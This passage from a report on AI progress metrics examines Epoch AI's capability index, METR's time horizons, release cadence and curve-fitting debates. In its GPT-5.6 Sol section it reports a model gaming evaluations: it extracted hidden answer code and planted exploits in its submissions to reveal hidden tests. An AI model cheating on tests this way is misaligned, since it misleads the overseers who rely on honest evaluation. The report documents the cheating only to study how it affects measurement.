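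The three-point rule screens out trivial updates, but it also favours developers that save up their improvements. Alder, which gains one point every month, would never qualify if each model were compared with the one before it, while Birch would qualify every July. Tunguz found that the industry's best score on the same index jumped by three points or more about every three and a half months.

### Other reasons to release more often

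Competition can lead developers to release models more often even if the models aren't improving any faster. In July 2026, Google began releasing models and updates almost monthly, which Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* describes as a response to rapid releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Segreto adds that developers used to save improvements for an annual flagship and now release them throughout the year. That switch considerably shortens the time between releases, but a developer can make it only once.

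Updating an existing model also costs less than training a new one from scratch, particularly if the model is small. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes how Google sped up its releases while falling behind its competitors. Google released four models in Flash, its line of small, fast models, between May and early September 2026. Its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June and had still not appeared. According to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try out changes in parallel. The first three scored 154.4, 154.1 and 157.1 on the ECI, so the second was no better than the first. After the fourth was released, Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index.

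Google offered an explanation closer to Mollick's. It said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped refine the models behind the fourth release, Gemini 3.8 Flash. If so, some self-improvement was under way at Google, which Mollick had left out, but it had not yet brought Google back to the frontier. Shao suggests that such methods may work more easily on small models.

Google's release rate rose again in the autumn. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October and had added Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon by 18 November, making four models in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis's headline on Neon's launch said that Google's releases were accelerating further, but according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Artificial Analysis called the gain over Carbon small, with a cost per task about 17% lower.

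The four models mostly formed a product range. In the line-up that Willison (2026) reproduces, Carbon scores 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, Neon scores 61, and Hydrogen, the cheap and fast version, scores 54. Only Argon and Carbon could have raised Google's best score by more than a point. Argon was already missing from the line-up because Neon had replaced it after seven weeks.

Still, the autumn releases changed Google's position. Before then, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* had put the company's chances of reaching the state of the art again at zero. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranked third overall on the index and first on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents. The missing flagship had been a poor predictor of what Google could build a few months later.

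Names also affect the count. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist John Licato describes AI development as a series of minor changes that a company eventually calls a major release. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford reports a rumour that OpenAI had considered the name "GPT-5" for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. The step from GPT-4 to "GPT-5" would then have been 11.4, 16.5 or 20.9 ECI points instead of 23.8, with the same models and release dates.

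### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Many people expected GPT-5 to be as large a step as GPT-4 had been. When it came out in August 2025, Wildeford called it an incremental step on benchmarks and "meh" to experts. *Notes and updates on GPT 5* describes an earlier expectation of another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but concludes that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4. It adds that this did not mean progress had stalled. The post describes GPT-5 as a product release, consisting of a family of models and a router that picks one for each request.

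GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, a very large gain. But it scored only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI released 23 other models in Epoch AI's table between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and these had already delivered about 90% of the gain. *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT 5* likewise describes GPT-5 as a consolidation of improvements that OpenAI had already been releasing.

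GPT-5 felt like a larger step to people who had been using older models. Someone who had followed every release gained 2.5 points, while someone who had stayed on the last version of GPT-4o gained more than 20 in a day. Wildeford called GPT-5 "a giant leap for normal people" in a subtitle.

Epoch AI tried to compare the leaps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as people at the time would have perceived them. It used different tests for each leap because GPT-4 and its successors had nearly maxed out most of the tests on which GPT-3 could score at all. The tests it chose were widely cited by the AI community in each period and difficult for the earlier model. Both leaps were dramatic, which is good evidence against the idea that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4. But the results don't allow a fair comparison of the leaps' sizes, since tests that the earlier model fails leave plenty of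 room for a large gain. On three of the tests, Epoch AI also had to use a later and probably better version of GPT-4, which may understate GPT-5's gain.

Mollick describes the opposite impression in the June essay, where steady doubling feels like a series of shocks. The same growth can give either impression, depending on how often a person tries a new model.

### From a count to a growth rate

Growth over a period is the number of record-setting releases multiplied by their average gain, so counting releases isn't enough to measure it. Six records raised the ECI frontier by 16.5 points in 2024, while seven raised it by 12.4 points in 2025. Someone who looked only at the counts would have thought 2025 was the faster year. Part of the difference in growth is due to timing, because o1 added six points two weeks before the end of 2024.

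Counts are more useful for judging how quickly improvements reach the public. At Anthropic's 2026 release rate, its newest public model is on average about two weeks old, compared with a month and a half in 2024. Outsiders therefore see progress sooner and in smaller steps, whether or not there is more progress overall. Measuring how much progress there is requires scoring every model on the same scale.

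## Growth rates from combined benchmark indexes

AI models released years apart rarely have scores on the same tests. A test that was hard in 2023 may now be so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks, while GPT-4 would score close to zero on some tests that separate today's best models. Combined indexes such as the ECI make these models comparable by linking tests through models that have scores on more than one.

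### How the ECI puts models and tests on one scale

The method that Ho and colleagues developed gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steeper for tests whose questions are more similar in difficulty.

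Suppose an old model takes only an easy test and scores 50%, while a new model takes only a hard test and also scores 50%. A third model takes both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. The old model's capability is 0, and the third model's is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. The third model's 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, because σ(−1) is 0.27, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3, three units ahead of the old model even though they never took the same test.

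The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, a score of 27% would put the third model only half a unit below the test's difficulty, and the new model's capability would be 2.5. Estimating the slopes from the data as well requires many models with overlapping sets of tests.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping every model with three or fewer scores. They had 255 unknown numbers to estimate. They started with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusted them by computer to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

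The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, whereas the ECI uses its two anchor models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Their growth rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

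The current index uses more data, with 59 benchmarks and 264 scored models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts test scores so that random guessing earns 0 and the highest achievable score earns 1. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers. This limited the achievable score there to 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. When a model has taken a test at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, only its best score counts. This shows what the model can do at its best, but it also gives a model with many test runs more chances at a lucky score.

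Epoch AI changed the fitting method on 4 November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The older method looked for the single set of capability and difficulty values that best fit the scores. The Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, then uses the scores to narrow those ranges.

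The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that a model's actual score on a test will typically differ from its expected score μ by 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is a number estimated for each test. The typical error is s when the expected score is 50%, but only 0.6s at 90% and 0.2s at 99%. Small differences between scores near 100% can therefore have a large effect on the results. The formula also doesn't work at exactly 100%, so an analyst has to clip perfect scores to slightly below 100%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of how to clip them affects the results.

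Summarizing each model with one number is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit by Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the variation on average. Its errors followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring higher than predicted on a coding test and several Claude models scoring lower than predicted on a test that uses images. The mix of tests therefore affects the growth rate, because an index full of coding tests will rise faster when developers concentrate on coding. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight in the fit, even though the questions would be the same.

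### Looking for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues found that growth almost doubled after April 2024, though the slope ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2 that they had set. To test how far to trust this finding, they ran their method on simulated data. When they doubled the pace of simulated progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months if the scores were only moderately noisy. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

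Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight curves to earlier scores and compared how well each predicted later ones. In the formulas below, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | It never changes |
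| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | It can change once, with a jump in level |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | It can change once, without a jump |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising |
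| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Fit to past data is a poor way to choose between the curves, because it gives the more flexible ones an unfair advantage. The quadratic, for example, becomes a straight line when c is zero, so it can never fit the past worse than a straight line. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with all the later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and compared again, repeating this until the data ran out. It measured the errors for the next release and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand to use the six-month period as the main test.

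Epoch AI did this for four metrics. Two were the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend the record back to March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. These two indexes use the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI, but give each question its own difficulty and slope.

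Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

Several curves with a rising pace also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. For each metric, it tested the winner by leaving out one observation at a time and comparing the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply that next year's gain will equal this year's, while an exponential implies a larger gain every year. The data from 2023 to early 2026 are good evidence that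 the pace increased, but not that it will keep increasing.

The agreement between three metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they overlap. The ECI's current inputs include METR's time horizons and most of the benchmarks behind the mathematics index, so a burst of progress in mathematics would raise both indexes. The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, since Epoch AI already knew when it drew up the list of curves that reasoning models had been a turning point.

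Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may differ because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on that kind of work in recent reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace. The WeirdML V2 results are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration, and they provide little evidence about whether progress sped up on other kinds of work.

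The main caveat is that the three accelerating metrics mostly measure programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether code runs or a numerical answer is correct, so developers can easily reward models for success and train them on huge numbers of problems. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check automatically, such as writing a good report. Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few have model scores covering a long enough period.

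### Four ways to prepare the release record

Before fitting any curve, an analyst has to decide what counts as a data point. Epoch AI ran its study with four versions of the data:

- *Record on release* uses only models that beat every earlier model when they came out, which is the usual choice.
- *Named releases* uses the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
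- *Daily maximum* gives every day a data point, the best score that any released model had reached by then.
- *Daily interpolated* also gives every day a data point, but draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The "record on release" version gives more weight to periods with more records. If developers set one record in one year and ten in the next, ten of the eleven points describe the second year, and the fitted line will mostly follow them. The "named releases" version avoids selecting only record-setting models, some of which scored high by luck, but it depends on how companies name their models. The daily versions weight each day equally, so a year with one release counts as much as a year with ten.

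The daily maximum has a different problem, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by one point every month for three years. The developer releases its best model at the start of each year, with scores of 100, 112 and 124. During the third year it switches to monthly releases, so the public score also rises by one point a month. The table shows the average daily score for each year.

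| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain, year 1 to 2 | Gain, year 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum | 100 | 112 | 129.5 | 12 | 17.5 |
| Daily interpolated | 106 | 118 | 130 | 12 | 12 |

Measured by the daily maximum, progress seems to speed up by almost half, although the developer's models improved at the same rate throughout. With yearly releases, the newest public model is on average half a year old, so it is six points behind the developer's best. With monthly releases, it is on average half a month old and half a point behind. Narrowing the gap adds 5.5 points to the third year's average. If monthly releases continued, the fourth year's gain would return to 12 points.

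Interpolation removes the false acceleration by spreading each gain over the whole period since the last record. In the real ECI data, o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, and o1, released that December, scored 142.7. On 30 October, halfway between the two releases, the daily maximum was still 136.6, while the interpolated score was 139.7.

No public model scored 139.7 that day, so the interpolated figure is a guess. It is a good guess if o1's developers improved the model gradually, but a poor one if they made a single discovery in December. Interpolation also cannot correct for shorter delays between training and release, which move the public scores to earlier dates.

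Daily data can also make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. The 352 daily values between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus all come from two scores. Removing a single day would have changed almost nothing, so Epoch AI tested its daily results by removing whole blocks, each containing 10% of the days.

The study's main conclusions held with all four versions. The acceleration appears even when interpolation spreads out the gains, so more frequent releases cannot explain it by themselves. However, all four versions use the same underlying scores, so their agreement does not rule out errors in the tests.

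### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the analysis in September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that had done so. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, a ratio of 2.2.

When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line began at 137.3, and the other line was at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

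Epoch AI classed seven named models and everything released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as reasoning models, and all others as non-reasoning. This simplification makes little difference to the lines, because only record-setting models affect them. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes made within a few months. Developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The analysis cannot show how much each change contributed.

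The slope of the faster line is more robust than that of the slower one. Leaving out o1-mini, the first point on the faster line, lowers its slope only from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4, the first point on the slower line, raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 and reduces the ratio between the slopes from 2.2 to 1.3. More than half of the difference between the two slopes therefore comes from GPT-4, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1.

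Starting the trend line at GPT-4 instead of Claude 3 Opus includes the slow year before other developers caught up. Neither choice is clearly right. Starting before GPT-4 would help, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extended the index back to December 2021. It found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The results of Ho and colleagues are similar, at about 8 and 16 when converted to ECI points.

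The 10.8 estimate also gives some reason to doubt that reasoning caused the whole acceleration, because it covers models without reasoning, from February 2024 to February 2025, and is well above the estimates for earlier years. Those models may have benefited from some of the same training changes as reasoning models, or other developers may just have been catching up after GPT-4.

The date of the change is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, the same month that Ho and colleagues found, but the first reasoning models came out that September. The estimated date is probably early because the fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to start rising faster before September to reach the higher level in time. Extending Epoch AI's two September lines backwards shows this effect, because they meet in early February 2024, seven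 months before o1-mini came out.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro

In the period after GPT-5, very uneven steps added up to a fairly steady trend. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April 2026. The frontier rose 11.7 points in 259 days, or 16.5 points a year, in six steps that averaged 2 points each.

| New record | Days since previous record | Gain, points | Pace, points a year | 90% interval for the new score |
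|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | 2 | 148.9 to 152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.8 | 24 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | 32 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | 7 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | 30 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 24 | 159.0 to 164.9 |

The individual steps give rates from about 2 to 32 points a year. The step to GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest rate but is smaller than three of the others. It looks fast because it came only 23 days after the previous record.

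Most of the steps are also smaller than their error bars. For four of the six models, the lower end of the interval is below the previous record, so the new model may not have been better. For the other two, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, the lower end is above the previous record, but not by much more than a point. The intervals make these comparisons look somewhat more uncertain than they are, because the models share some errors.

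The total gain is much more certain than any of the steps. GPT-5 is an anchor, so its score has no error by definition, and the uncertainty in the gain is just the interval on GPT-5.5 Pro's score. The gain is between 9.0 and 14.9 points, or 13 to 21 points a year. The long-run trend of 14 points a year is within that range, so these eight and a half months are not good evidence of a further acceleration.

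The measured growth rate also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power on each answer, so comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 Pro mixes improvement in the model with the effect of extra computing power. The standard GPT-5.5 came out on the same day as the Pro version and scored 158.7, which gives a pace of 12 points a year since GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5 Pro, released in October, with GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, gives 21 points a year. Both comparisons are reasonable, and their results differ by almost as much as the two ends of the error range.

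Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points after almost a year, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by the same margin after two months. A larger gain followed sooner after GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier by almost 3 points six weeks later, while the frontier took nearly four months to rise by 3.5 points after Claude 3 Opus.

### The projection for December 2026

Epoch AI's September analysis also projects that the reasoning line will reach 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of them. It then added the usual scatter of record-setters around the line to account for uneven steps. The interval assumes that the trend stays straight.

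That assumption has failed before. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year because reasoning models arrived almost immediately. The small error is some reassurance that a straight line works over a single year, though it comes from only one turning point.

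The projection gives the score expected of a new record-setting model released on a given date. The line keeps rising between records, so the current record falls below it. In mid-August, for example, the line was at 164.5, two points above Claude Fable 5's record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored within 1.5 points of that record.

By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Zvi's *AI #195* described them as level. Their rank does not show whether the projection was right, since a score of 163 would have been enough to pass Fable 5. The bottom of the projected range is 2.7 points above Fable 5, and the middle is 6.3 points above it.

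Comparing the projection directly with the current scores could also be misleading, because those scores come from the new Bayesian fit. Both methods use the same two anchors, but the newest models score far above GPT-5, where the methods need not agree. If the change of method moved the top scores by two points, that would equal more than seven weeks of progress at the current trend. A fair check would refit the line to the new scores of the models up to Fable 5, then compare Fable 5.2 and Astra with it.

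Even a score inside the interval would be weak evidence that the pace had held, because a wide range of growth rates would produce one. Fable 5 came out a little under six months before 3 December. In that time, the score would reach the bottom of the interval if it grew by only 6 points a year, the same as the old trend for models without reasoning, and the top if it grew by 26 points a year.

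## Growth rates from tasks timed on people

A score of 150 on the ECI means little except in comparison with other ECI scores. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, so their growth rate shows how quickly the tasks that models can complete are getting longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

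Each task usually has about four timed human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure for those.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, using the same function σ as the ECI:

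chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives the length of task at which the model should succeed 80% of the time:

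80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a time horizon of 12 hours, and a slope of about 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results for it. Its predicted chance of success is 60% on a six-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only about 70 minutes.

When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

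The last step is to plot the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for the record-setting models and fit a straight line. METR does not use release dates to calculate the time horizons themselves, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is an observation and not built into the method.

### How the start date changes the doubling time

METR's original seven-month doubling time covered models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives the doubling times under both suites and the yearly growth multiples they imply.

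| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (3.6×) | 196.5 days (3.6×) |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (4.6×) | 130.8 days (6.9×) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days (10×) | 88.6 days (17×) |

Estimates of growth for much the same models range from 3.6 to 17 times a year, depending on the start date and the task suite. METR still describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

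The top row barely changes because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old scores in both lines. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

Among models released from 2023 onwards, older ones scored lower on the new suite and newer ones scored higher. The original GPT-4's score fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gain between them therefore grew from 26-fold to 61-fold, which shortens the doubling time from 188 days to 148, even though the models and their release dates are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for choosing them, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

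METR also changed the software that runs the tests. It judged the effect small, but on the old tasks alone, the gain from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 was 31-fold with the old software and 45-fold with the new.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on the new suite since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of about 5 to 11 times a year. METR gave no interval for the trend lines that start in 2024. Those lines cover less than two years, so the 17-fold figure is the least certain in the table, but it best describes the recent pace.

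Some of the fast growth measured in 2024 may have come from how the tasks' difficulty varies with their length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

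The best models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes several of these easy doublings, but growth stayed fast afterwards. Above the flat stretch, the time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 97 days.

### The top of the task suite

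That 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours and narrowed the interval to 5 to 66 hours.

The mistake was a penalty term that made every curve a little too shallow. It tended to lower weak models' scores and raise strong models' scores, which made growth look faster than it was. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

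Opus 4.6's interval is still wide because only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks above 8 hours and notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Because Opus 4.6 fails so few long tasks, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends largely on the curve's shape.

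That shape depends heavily on results from tasks that should be easy. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it drops to 50% only at longer task lengths. Removing those failures allowed the curve to fall more steeply.

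A handful of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them.

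The table shows how these differences affect the doubling time calculated from only two models. The earlier model's score is the same in every row.

| Opus 4.6's time horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 163 days | 144 days |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 153 days | 122 days |
| 12 hours (corrected) | 138 days | 97 days |
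| 14.5 hours (first published) | 133 days | 90 days |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 104 days | 57 days |

Estimates of the latest model's time horizon differ by a factor of twelve. They give a doubling time of about three and a half to five and a half months when growth is measured over the three years since GPT-4, and of under two to almost five months when it is measured over one year. METR's data are therefore good evidence of fast growth since 2023, but weak evidence that growth sped up again in early 2026. Lee also concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

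The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are probably the ones METR overestimated most, which would inflate the scores of the best models. A rough adjustment for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40% but hardly changes the time horizons of models released before Opus 4.5. The adjustment is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a true effect of zero.

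In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so this result is closer to a lower limit than an exact estimate.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The next problem was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

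Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved honestly, but it understates ability if the model could have solved the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives a model that stole the answer to a long task the same credit as one that did the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

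Compared with Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, the first result implies no growth, the second about 70-fold growth per year, and the third more than 1,000-fold. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but an assessment based partly on the trend can't also be new evidence for it.

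### Does a curve that levels off fit as well?

Growth that looks exponential is often the first half of an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential does. They fitted the curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

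Growth looked slower in late 2025. o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes seven months later, which implies a doubling about every nine months. But METR's interval for the later model ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and METR described it as on trend.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 on the time horizons, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error is about 5 minutes rather than 18. The comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. A 5-minute error is small for GPT-5, whose time horizon is 138 minutes, but it is about as large as GPT-4's time horizon. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on models outside the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all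 of this. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have refuted METR.

METR objects to S-curves because the data show no slowdown. It adds that the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The simple S-curve failed quickly. Such a curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and models from around June 2025, when it was steepest, scored between 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling must have been roughly three and a half hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours in December 2025, about seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate had a wide interval, but Opus 4.6 followed at 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 16 or more. METR's newer suite gives somewhat higher scores (55% higher for GPT-5), but that increase is far too small to explain how far these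 models exceeded the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting version, which splits a model's ability into two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying model, "reasoning" is the quality of its step-by-step thinking, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. In the fit, growth in base ability was fastest in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would be fastest in June 2026. The product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for years because a new technology takes off as an old one levels off, but the product levels off once the last curve does.

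This version is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that, so the strong models of early 2026 are not evidence against it. The underlying disagreement is over whether developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, which fitting a curve to past scores cannot resolve.

METR's old suite could not test the forecast either, because it stopped giving reliable results just before the two curves separate. Other evidence makes a plateau that began in July unlikely. METR published an updated chart on 20 November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. New models also took the lead on the ECI in the autumn. A mild slowdown, however, would be hard to see after only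 a few months.

### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

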